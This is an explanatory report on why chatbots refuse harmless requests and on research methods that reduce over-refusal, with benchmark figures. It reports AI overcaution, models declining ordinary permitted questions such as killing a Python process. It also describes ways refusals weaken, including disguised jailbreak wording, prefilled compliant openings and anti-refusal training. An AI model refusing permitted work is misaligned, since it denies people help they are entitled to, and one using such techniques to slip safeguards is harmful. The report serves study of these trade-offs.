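# How chatbots are trained to refuse less, and what they produce afterwards

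## How chatbots learn to refuse, and where refusals can be loosened

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, either entirely, by saying they cannot help, or in part, for example by leaving out a dangerous step. This caution is useful when someone asks how to poison a neighbour, but it can also get in the way of a dog owner who asks which garden plants are poisonous. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal, and it often happens because the request resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

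Developers sometimes make a model refuse less, either on purpose or as a side effect of training it for something else. They can do this in several ways because several parts of a chatbot produce its refusals. The term "guardrails" covers everything that limits a chatbot's output: behaviour learned in training, standing instructions from the company, and filters outside the model.

### One model, stage by stage

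Most large companies publish little about what their models learn from. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes nearly everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, the code and the intermediate versions behind a family of language models. One of these, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, comes with enough documentation to follow it from the first stage to the last. (The 7B stands for 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

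Training began with text prediction, or pretraining. The model processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages, scientific papers and other sources, and training adjusted its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on 50 billion tokens with many long documents. Text prediction does not treat requests that ought to go unanswered differently from other text, so a model at this stage continues a harmful question with whatever would plausibly come next. Since the training data inevitably include unsafe material, as Lu and colleagues at Huawei point out, the continuation may well be an answer.

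Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. It starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests paired with the replies the developer wants. Training still raises the probability of each next token, but the tokens now belong to a sample answer. The team behind Olmo 3 Instruct trained it on 2,152,112 prompts at this stage, of which 110,295, about 5%, came from three collections of safety prompts. They started from a sibling model that had already had a round of instruction tuning, which included its own safety prompts.

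A chatbot can learn to refuse from a small share of its training examples. Lu and colleagues at Huawei cite 2023 work by Bianchi and others, in which a share of about 5% refusal examples was often enough to get safe replies to some 95% of harmful prompts. Lu's team repeated the recipe, mixing 1,000 harmful requests and polite refusals into 20,000 ordinary examples. Two of their three models then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful. This training gives a model a refusal boundary, a line between the requests it answers and the requests it declines. The examples determine where the line falls, without anyone setting it explicitly, and harmless prompts can land on the wrong side because, to the model, they closely resemble harmful ones.

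The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the reply labelled better relative to the one labelled worse. About 10% of Olmo 3 Instruct's 259,922 prompts at this stage came from the safety collections. For some pairs, the team took the better reply from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family. For others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored four replies, and the team kept the best and the worst. Whether training favoured refusing a given request therefore depended on what the larger model wrote or on GPT-4.1's scores.

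The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For Olmo 3, a program scores each answer to a mathematics problem as 1 or 0, test cases check computer code, and another language model grades open-ended chat replies between 0 and 1. The 171,950 prompts cover precise instruction-following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no safety category. A refusal is therefore rewarded only if the chat grader rates it well.

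Ettinger and colleagues tested the model after each stage on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless requests in the elaborate wording people use to trick chatbots.

| After this stage | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 80.9% | 88.1% |
| Preference training | 72.5% | 96.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 98.0% |

From the first row to the last, needless refusals fell from 11.9% to 2.0%, and the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 19.1% to 30.9%. The later stages aimed at capability and at concise, usable answers, so this looks like a by-product, though the figures alone are not enough to confirm it. Safety worsened on disguised requests, but on HarmBench, a test set with more plainly worded harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 87.7% to 94.9% over the same stages.

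A company that puts such a model into a product usually adds a system prompt and filters, which are separate from the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the finished model receives before the user's message. The filters check requests before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. Olmo 3 is free to download, so anyone can run it without either.

### Four places where caution can change

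Developers can loosen refusals most directly by changing the training examples. They can remove examples of refusals, or add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with proper answers. A more drastic option is anti-refusal training, which uses examples of compliance with requests the model would have declined. This can produce a helpful-only model, which follows every request regardless of harm and is used mainly for research and testing.

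Rewards work less directly, and the people or programs that do the scoring often follow a written policy on what a good reply looks like. OpenAI publishes its policy, the *Model Spec* (2025), which in the version of 27 October 2025 sorts instructions by authority. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can set or change a system-level rule. Below these come the instructions of developers who build products on the models, then those of users, and finally guidelines that even an implicit instruction can override. For example, a user who asks for the voice of a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to place as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

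Under such a scheme, a company can loosen a rule without deleting it by moving it down a level. It can also change what counts as a good reply. For example, a safe completion helps as far as the safety rules allow, whereas an older policy might have offered only full compliance or refusal. A new policy changes the model only once the model is trained to follow it, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

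Changing the system prompt requires no training. An engineer edits a few sentences, and the new instructions apply from the next conversation. OpenAI reserves the right to use system prompts to vary its rules by product and by type of user, for instance by age. It also notes that outside developers may not know that these prompts exist or what they contain, and the same is true of ordinary users.

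Filters are programs separate from the model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes WildGuard, a classifier widely used in research, which checks whether a request is harmful, whether the reply refuses, and whether the reply is harmful. A company can put a classifier like this between the model and the public and block whatever it flags. To loosen the filter, the company can require stronger evidence of harm or drop a topic from the filter's list. This doesn't change the model, which may have been writing the same replies before the filter let them through.

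### Why a late change works quickly

A late-stage pivot is a change in the aim of training, made in its last stages or between product releases. It can alter a model's behaviour quickly and with little data because of how the model learned to refuse.

Chatbots learn caution late in training and from relatively few examples, a thousand among twenty thousand in the Huawei experiment. A few thousand refusals do not erase what a model learned in pretraining, so a developer who wants it to answer does not need to teach it the answer. Whether the model refuses also tends to be settled early in the reply. Lu and colleagues at Huawei cite earlier work which found that the first token largely determines whether a reply will be safe, since each later token depends on those before it. A modest shift in the probability of a few opening words can turn a refusal into a full answer.

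*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), a study from EPFL and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, measured how easily models lose their refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. It used models of about 1 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The researchers copied one partly pretrained model and trained each copy on a different final batch of pretraining text. Each batch was 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. After identical instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, all the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction-following.

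The researchers then trained every copy on 60,000 preference pairs that were not specifically about safety. They define refusal erosion as the resulting drop in the refusal rate on harmful requests. Averaged over three test sets, the drop was 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on 4,000 problems about finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers also reduced refusals, by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. When two copies were trained on the same safety text and general web text in opposite orders, the one trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals on all three test sets.

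These models are tiny and early in their training, and the protective effect of the safety text shrank to about half a point when the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to a model already trained on 4 trillion. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so the refusals that survived were not especially well targeted. The general mechanism probably carries over to larger models: training that never rewards refusal can weaken it.

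Late training can also make a model more cautious. Ettinger and colleagues built a larger model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, that reasons at length before it answers. They later extended its reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, which again included no safety category. On WildJailbreak, the share of harmful requests it declined rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

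All this makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a commercial chatbot has changed. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question in March and answers it in April. The cause could be new training examples, a new scoring rule, a deletion from the system prompt or a more tolerant filter. If the model is free to download, a researcher can rule out the last two by running it without the company's prompt and filters. With a closed product, the evidence usually has to come from the company or a leak. Matching answers also prove little. In the EPFL experiment, the copies behaved almost identically after instruction tuning, and the difference in their earlier training data showed only after further training.

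### Counting two kinds of error

Two rates show how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The first is the share of harmful requests it answers, and the second, the over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model can reach zero on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything, so one rate means little without the other. K2-V2 Instruct, an open model that Ettinger and colleagues included for comparison, refused 99.6% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It still had the highest average safety score of the eight models and model versions compared.

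Test sets for over-refusal consist of harmless requests that look harmful. The best known is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 harmless one-sentence questions in English, 25 for each of ten types. One type plays on homonyms, such as the "kill" in the Python question. A model that complied with everything would get full marks on these, so *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful counterparts, with as little of the wording changed as possible. The counterparts serve as a check but are not a full test of safety. The over-refusal rate is calculated from the 250 harmless prompts alone, as *Safety for Whom?* states.

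OR-Bench is larger, with 80,000 prompts that a language model generated across ten topics. A subset called OR-Bench-Hard holds harmless and borderline prompts that models find difficult, and OR-Bench-Toxic holds harmful ones for contrast. Refusal rates from different sets are not comparable. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on several sets and found average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest, 6.2% on OR-Bench and 40.5% on its own set. It kept only prompts that at least one model had refused, which partly explains the high figure. None of these rates measures how often a chatbot refuses ordinary users, whose questions mostly look nothing like the test prompts.

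Researchers also need a way to decide which replies count as refusals. A simple method is to search each reply for stock phrases. Lu and colleagues at EPFL searched the first 300 characters for ten phrases, including "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and found that the results matched those of WildGuard, a classifier, on 97–99% of replies. But *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports that the two methods gave different refusal rates for the same replies, and warns that a fall in stock openings can overstate the fall in refusals. A model may drop the apology and still not help. Classifiers can also produce errors. The evaluation code behind *Safety for Whom?* counted a classifier result as a non-refusal if it could not read it.

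Yes-or-no scoring also has no category for a reply that helps with only the safe part of a request. Zhang and colleagues added a middle category for these replies. On their test, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, complied fully with 87.5% of harmless prompts, but the figure rose to 99.7% when safe partial answers also counted as useful. Figures from before and after a model is loosened are comparable only if they use the same prompts, detector and treatment of partial answers.

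### What a looser boundary costs

To see how the two rates interact, suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless, and its developer replaces a cautious model with a loosened one.

| Invented figures | Cautious model | Loosened model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | 990 (10%) | 198 (2%) |
| Harmful requests answered (of 100) | 5 (5%) | 15 (15%) |
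| All errors | 995 | 213 |

The loosened model makes 792 fewer needless refusals, but it answers 15 harmful requests instead of 5. By the crude measure of total errors it is far better, handling 97.9% of requests correctly, compared with about 90% before. A larger share of its refusals are also of harmful requests (85 of 283, compared with 95 of 1,085 before).

Avoiding 792 refusals at the rate of 10 extra harmful answers works out to about 79 avoided refusals for each extra harmful answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Most people would probably accept it if the extra answers contained crude insults, but not if one of them helped somebody make a weapon. The ratio also depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. It equals the number of harmless requests per harmful one, multiplied by the fall in the over-refusal rate and divided by the rise in the rate of harmful answers,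 which here is 99 × 0.08 ÷ 0.10. With the same two models, the ratio would fall to about 7 if one request in ten were harmful, as might happen in a product that attracts abuse, and rise to about 800 if one in a thousand were.

Developers who loosen their models stress the first row of the table. OpenAI lists its users' freedom, as far as is safe and feasible, as a leading principle, and argues that overly restrictive products will lose out in an open market. Zhang and colleagues, of Dartmouth College and Amazon, argue that many requests have both an innocent and a dangerous reading, and that a flat refusal withholds information from the person who meant the innocent one.

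The case against loosening starts from the second row. A person who meets a needless refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but nobody can take back a harmful answer, and it may hurt someone who never used the chatbot. Small rates also matter at scale, because at the invented rates above, a service with a million requests a day would give 1,000 more harmful answers daily. A company sees user satisfaction in its figures at once, while harm may surface late or somewhere the company does not look.

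The two sides disagree less if a developer can lower one error rate without raising the other. In the invented example, the boundary moved, so the chatbot refused fewer harmful and harmless requests alike. Lu and colleagues at Huawei observe that attempts to reduce over-refusal typically also weaken a model's rejection of harmful requests, but they attribute this to models not distinguishing the two kinds of request well enough, which training might improve.

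## Experiments on reducing refusals of harmless requests

A typical safety-training dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with proper answers. The three models that Lu and colleagues at Huawei trained this way still rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful. Research teams have proposed several explanations for these mistaken refusals, mostly in 2026, and have tested remedies based on them.

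### Why refusals spread

All requests pass through the same parameters, so a training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one request also changes its replies to others. Lu's team measured how strongly this links any two requests. For each request they took the gradient, which records how the model's output would shift if each parameter changed slightly, and compared the two gradients to get a similarity score, K. When the model trains on refusing request A, the effect on request B is roughly proportional to that score:

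change in the probability of refusing B ∝ K(A, B)

As an invented example, if a training step makes refusal 1 percentage point more likely for a request very similar to the one trained on, it makes refusal about half a point more likely for a request half as similar.

The team calculated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that looked harmful was high from the start and hardly changed during training. Safety training therefore taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell these two kinds of prompts apart.

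The effect also partly extended to ordinary requests. When asked to describe how a hurricane forms, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave about 10% probability to a list of stock refusals in the early and middle phases of training, though it still answered the question. That figure comes from a single prompt, but the average probability of these refusals across 300 ordinary instructions also rose sharply.

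In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what harmful and harmless requests have in common. Most of the wording in a harmful request is innocent. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model trained to refuse it learns to associate those phrases with refusal too. Xue's team calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

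To test whether models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones from training, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 that other developers had already stripped of most refusals. Before safety training, it declined 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them, and after training that also included ordinary instructions, it declined 71.4%. When the researchers reworded the requests to resemble the originals less, the model trained on both declined 45.4%. This is good evidence that refusals depend on resemblance to the harmful requests, although it doesn't show which words trigger them.

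Other researchers have looked for signs in a model's internal activity that it confuses harmless requests with harmful ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on this activity to separate harmful from ordinary prompts. The classifiers did this well in three models, but they grouped harmless prompts that models tend to refuse with the harmful ones. They were trained only on clear cases, however, so they may have learned to detect dangerous subjects rather than harmful intent.

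Models over-refuse even when their training data include borderline prompts with helpful answers, which the work above does not fully explain. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) attributes this to how training steps add up. Refusals are very similar to one another, so the steps from harmful examples point in nearly the same direction and accumulate, while the steps from helpful answers point in different directions because those answers vary from prompt to prompt.

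For a borderline prompt, Chen's team defines a refusal margin:

margin = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

A training step on harmful examples raises this margin if it aligns more closely with the change that would make a refusal more likely than with the one that would make the helpful answer more likely. The researchers found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023. They also plotted the model's internal activity. Harmful and borderline prompts were visibly separate in a middle layer but increasingly overlapped in later ones. If the overlap is real, the model has some of the information needed to tell them apart but loses it before producing an answer. But the plots show only two dimensions of a much larger space, so the later overlap may be partly an effect of the plotting.

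### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

The trigger account suggests that the harmless examples in safety training should resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 harmless instructions and answers, with a set of 248 harmless requests made from the triggers. They used three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, a variant of it in which each training refusal follows a few compliant opening words, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward.

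The table averages the results over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones. For Llama 2, each harmful request was followed by the beginning of a compliant reply, which makes the request harder to refuse.

| Model and training | Harmless refused: general examples | Harmless refused: matched examples | Harmful answered: general examples | Harmful answered: matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
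| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 89.6% | 28.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 67.5% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, compliant openings | 57.3% | 22.2% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 13.3% |

Training on harmless examples matched to similar harmful ones cut needless refusals by more than half in every comparison, but it also increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered. When the researchers made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones, refusals on one set of ordinary conversations rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while answers to one set of harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. The matched examples seem to make the model more willing to answer both kinds of request, rather than better at telling them apart.

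The comparison also makes the method look better than it should. After training with the general examples, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of primary-school mathematics problems, so it had learned to refuse almost everything and had a lot of room to improve. It refused 99.9% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts, whereas the models that Lu's team trained with the same general collection answered between 34% and 72% of them. Xue and colleagues write that their fine-tuning brought refusals below the models' starting level, but nine of their ten figures for fine-tuning are above that level and the other equals it, at zero.

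The gains were largest in mathematics and database queries. With the matched examples, refusals of requests involving SQL, a language for querying databases, fell from 99.1% to 5.4%, and refusals of mathematics problems fell just as steeply. Xue's team attributes this to words such as "inject" and "drop", which can signal danger in a conversation about safety but have ordinary technical meanings. In SQL, for example, "drop" is the command that deletes a table. This explanation is plausible for databases, but it can hardly explain the result for mathematics problems, where such words are rare.

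Xue's team measured both error rates by keyword search. This method can count a useless reply as an answer, so it may somewhat overstate the rise in harmful answers.

### Teaching the difference first

Lu and colleagues tried to lower the similarity score K itself by adding a stage before ordinary safety training, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. This stage uses contrastive training to adjust the model's internal activity in a middle layer, rather than teaching it to write replies. The activity becomes more similar for two prompts of the same kind and less similar for a harmless and a harmful prompt, and the training focuses most on the pairs that are hardest to separate. Later layers stay fixed. The refusals learned in safety training should then spread less easily to harmless prompts.

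On Qwen2.5-7B, the extra stage raised the share of difficult OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 95% to 94%. On Llama-3-8B, the share of prompts answered rose from 59% to 85% and the share of safe replies fell from 93% to 91%. Both measures improved only on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 72% to 83% for prompts answered and from 72% to 81% for safe replies. The researchers also tried adding the same XSTest prompts to safety training as ordinary examples. This helped much less on Qwen2.5-7B, which then answered 53% of the OR-Bench prompts, and did not help the other two models on that set.

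Reducing refusals also lowered general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and from 56% to 51% on a harder science test.

Chen and colleagues later retested this method alongside their own, GOAL. During safety training, GOAL removes the part of each borderline prompt's update that lies along the ten main directions of the updates from harmful examples. It leaves the harmful examples' updates unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse. A contrastive term also pushes harmful and borderline prompts apart in the final layer. The small training set contained 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline requests.

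| Model | Treatment | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests not answered | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 73.5% | 0.2% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 34.0% | 2.1% |
| | Lu's method | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| | GOAL | 23.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | None | 80.0% | 0.2% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| | Lu's method | 38.1% | 2.1% |
| | GOAL | 27.0% | 0.2% |
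| Gemma-7B-it | None | 37.8% | 2.5% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| | Lu's method | 37.0% | 4.7% |
| | GOAL | 29.9% | 1.2% |

On the two Llama models, plain fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in needless refusals. Training on a hundred borderline prompts with good answers was enough to cut them by about half on this test, and GOAL removed a further 11 to 14 points. In these tests, models treated with GOAL never answered more harmful requests than models given plain fine-tuning. Compared with the untreated versions, the smaller Llama answered slightly more harmful requests after GOAL, the larger one answered the same share, and Google's Gemma answered fewer.

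In the retest, contrastive training as Lu's team designed it beat plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons, across five sets of harmless prompts and three models, and it scored lower on safety every time. However, Lu's method is meant to come before safety training, and Chen's team applied it to chat models that had already had extensive safety training. Separating harmful from harmless prompts may be easier before a model has learned to refuse both. GOAL combines altered updates with a contrastive term, and each worked less well alone. On the smaller Llama, the share of unanswered prompts was 28% with only the altered updates and 31% with only the contrastive term.

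### Opposing rewards for reasoning and answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice that an alarming request is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that open models make little use of this chance. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts in disguised wording. The reasoning mostly stayed safe throughout, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar suspect that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already reached.

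They argue that a model should be able to think through the dangerous reading of a request and still answer safely, much as it can try a wrong step in a maths problem and then correct it. Their method, from June 2026, therefore uses reinforcement learning with two opposing rewards for harmful requests. The first is higher when the reasoning is more harmful, up to a cap, and the second is higher when the final answer is safer. The second reward depends on the content of the reply, as in OpenAI's training of GPT-5. For harmless requests, the reward measures only helpfulness.

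The researchers needed three attempts to make this work. They first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole text. The model soon learned to give safe answers, and could then score higher only by reasoning more harmfully. It began to reason this way about harmless requests too, which made its answers to them less helpful. The researchers then left out the outputs whose answers already had the highest safety score, but the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. The third version worked by applying each reward only to its own part of the text.

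The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety under attack with willingness to answer harmless prompts. A model that received only the reward for a safe answer scored 0.892, and a larger safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two rates:

score = √((safety² + compliance²) ÷ 2)

A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both safety and answering harmless prompts, or 100% on safety with only about 85.5% of harmless prompts answered. A model that refused everything would score 0.707. Kim and Kumar plot the two rates separately but do not give the figures, so the score alone cannot show whether both kinds of error fell.

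There is firmer evidence for one part of the claim, that SEAR-1.5B learned to recover somewhat better from a harmful start to its reasoning. The researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model and let it continue. On two sets of harmful prompts, SEAR-1.5B's answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model trained only on safe answers. The training would still cause a problem for a company that shows users the model's reasoning, because it encourages the model to include material there that the answer must leave out.

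### Refusals without the stock phrase

In *Refuse without Refusal*, published in September, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests the same and changed the wording of the training refusals. A typical refusal opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. They made several versions of the same 256 refusals, mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned models that had not been instruction-tuned before on the results.

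The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and for Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. The harmless requests come from XSTest and the harmful ones from a set called MaliciousInstruct. Partial refusals of the harmless requests are counted as refusals.

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless refused: Llama | Harmless refused: Mistral | Harmful answered: Llama | Harmful answered: Mistral |
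|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 61% | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock phrase only | 52% | 44% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 40% | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Reason only | 29% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 20% | 17% | 5% | 8% |

Moving the stock refusal phrase to the end of the training responses reduced refusals of harmless requests, and leaving it out reduced them further. When asked how to blow up a balloon, a Llama model trained on the full refusals declined and advised caution with balloons. The version trained only on the reasons for refusing explained how to inflate one, and still warned against blowing up a house.

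Without the stock phrase, Llama and Mistral became slightly less safe on some tests. They answered 4 to 6 percentage points more of the requests in MaliciousInstruct. On another set of plainly worded harmful requests, the share answered stayed at 2% for Llama and rose from 1% to 4% for Mistral. On four sets that include disguised or adversarial requests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 21% to 20% for Llama and from 16% to 15% for Mistral.

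Repetition seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered 44% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 71% without the phrase, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. When they used 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, it answered 55%. A model can easily learn a fixed opening and associate it with a surface feature of the request, such as an alarming word.

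To test this, the researchers added the stock phrase only to refusals of requests that contained one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share did not change for "drug" and "steal" questions, and it fell by only 2 points for "kill" questions. The result for "money" is weaker evidence because the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase accompanied that word, but also fell to 42% when it accompanied any of the other four.

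Leaving out the refusal phrase would be a marked change from how chatbots refuse now. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that about 90% of refusals were explicit and that on average only 3% began with an explanation. An explicit refusal makes it clear that the chatbot has declined, which users may not realise if they get only a warning.

The effect also appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim placed a few sample exchanges in the prompt of an untuned Llama model. The model answered 81% of XSTest prompts when the sample refusals gave only reasons, and 52% when they also included the stock phrase.

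### A remedy that leaves the model unchanged

A developer can also intervene while the model is writing. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) examines a case in which Qwen3-8B refused a harmless question about killing in a video game. At the first word of the reply, the model gave "I" a probability of 60.8%, and "I" led into a refusal. "Sure" was among the five most likely words, but at only 0.41%. A compliant opening was therefore available, though a probability this low isn't evidence that the model came close to producing it.

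The paper's method, AdaCD, calculates the probabilities for each of the first few words of a reply twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse. The difference shows which words carry the refusal. AdaCD makes those words more likely if the top word under the refusal prompt is also the top word normally, and its normal probability is at least 90% of its probability under the refusal prompt. Otherwise, AdaCD makes them less likely. In the video-game case, "I" was the top word normally, but at only 60.8%. If its probability under the refusal prompt had been, say, 99%, the normal figure would have fallen short of the required 89%, and AdaCD would have steered away from refusing.

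Qi's team tested three models on three sets of harmless prompts and three of harmful ones. The average refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 32.6% to 16.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 41.2% to 33.0% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 14.8% to 7.9% for Qwen3-8B, a mean reduction of 10.35 percentage points. The refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed above 99% for all three models, falling 0.18 points for Llama 3 and rising slightly for the other two.

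An older method, which weakens refusal words for every request, reduced needless refusals almost as much, to 19.9% on Llama 3, but refusals of harmful prompts fell from 99.3% to 91.5%. Switching between strengthening and weakening these words therefore does most to protect safety. But the safety test was easy, because the unmodified models already refused more than 99% of the harmful prompts. It provides little evidence about requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful, where a wrong decision to weaken a refusal is most likely.

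### From small open models to deployed chatbots

AdaCD reduced needless refusals on Gemma 2 and Qwen3 without answering more harmful requests, at least on these easy tests. GOAL did the same on Gemma and the larger Llama, and on all three models when compared with plain fine-tuning. The contrastive stage did so only on the smallest of the three models Lu's team trained. With matched examples, and with refusals that omit the stock phrase, models answered more harmful requests on some tests, though in the second case the increase was small compared with the fall in needless refusals. The combined score for the competing rewards does not show whether they reduced needless refusals without increasing answers to harmful requests.

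Size is one reason to doubt that these results apply to the large commercial chatbots. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and none of the teams tested its remedy in a chatbot with real users. Lu and colleagues name scale as a limitation and hope that companies with larger models will repeat the work. Kim and Kim found the same pattern in additional models of other sizes, but none of these had more than 80 billion parameters. Larger models may already be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would leave less room for improvement. Of the three models in the AdaCD experiment, Qwen3 refused the fewest harmless prompts at the start and gained the fewest points, which hints at this kind of limit.

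The experiments also used unusual starting models. Kim and Kim started with models that had no instruction tuning, Xue and colleagues mostly with models that someone had already modified to remove refusals, and Chen and colleagues partly with Llama 2 models that left more than 70% of the difficult harmless prompts unanswered. A large gain in these models does not predict the gain in a product that its developer has already tuned to reduce complaints.

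Deployed chatbots also run with a system prompt, and Qi and colleagues found that a few words in it can substantially raise or lower refusals. AdaCD compares a refusing version of the model with one that has no system prompt, so a company would have to recalibrate AdaCD for its own system prompt. The company would also need to run the model twice for the opening words of every reply.

In most of these experiments, the safety training came last. In a commercial model, other training usually follows and can again change which requests the model refuses, as it did in the EPFL experiment and in Olmo 3. A developer that used one of these methods early in post-training would have to measure again at the end how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones.

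## OpenAI's replacement of refusals with safe completions in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new kind of safety training that rewards safe completions instead of training the model to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and OpenAI's own tests of it. Unlike the remedies researchers tried on small open models, this one was used in a commercial chatbot, which outside groups soon tested.

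### Judging the request

Refusal training treats every request as either safe or unsafe. This works when someone openly asks how to make a bomb, but many questions have both innocent and dangerous uses. Yuan's team calls these dual-use questions. Their main example is a request for the electrical set-up needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could come from somebody preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb.

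OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 with refusal training, answered this question in full, with a calculation and a list of parts. The researchers then reworded it, bluntly asking how to light such a charge. They were requesting the same information, but o3 refused in a single sentence. They call the reworded version malicious, although neither version mentions hurting anyone. A small change in phrasing was apparently enough to make o3 refuse.

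Under a rule like this, a model can give a detailed answer to someone with bad intentions who writes like an engineer, and refuse a fireworks technician who asks bluntly. In biology and cybersecurity, where many questions are dual-use, the people who write the rules must either have the model refuse whole subjects, such as virology, or accept that some detailed answers will help people who mean harm.

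OpenAI had refined its safety training twice before GPT-5. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's short summary of the research, describes Rule-Based Rewards as the company's method for balancing helpfulness and safety in GPT-4. This method splits the written policy into clauses and uses them to give the model more detailed feedback during reinforcement learning. For o1 and o3, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the policy before it replies. o3 could therefore consider the policy when deciding how to respond, but it was still trained to choose between complying and refusing.

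### Judging the reply

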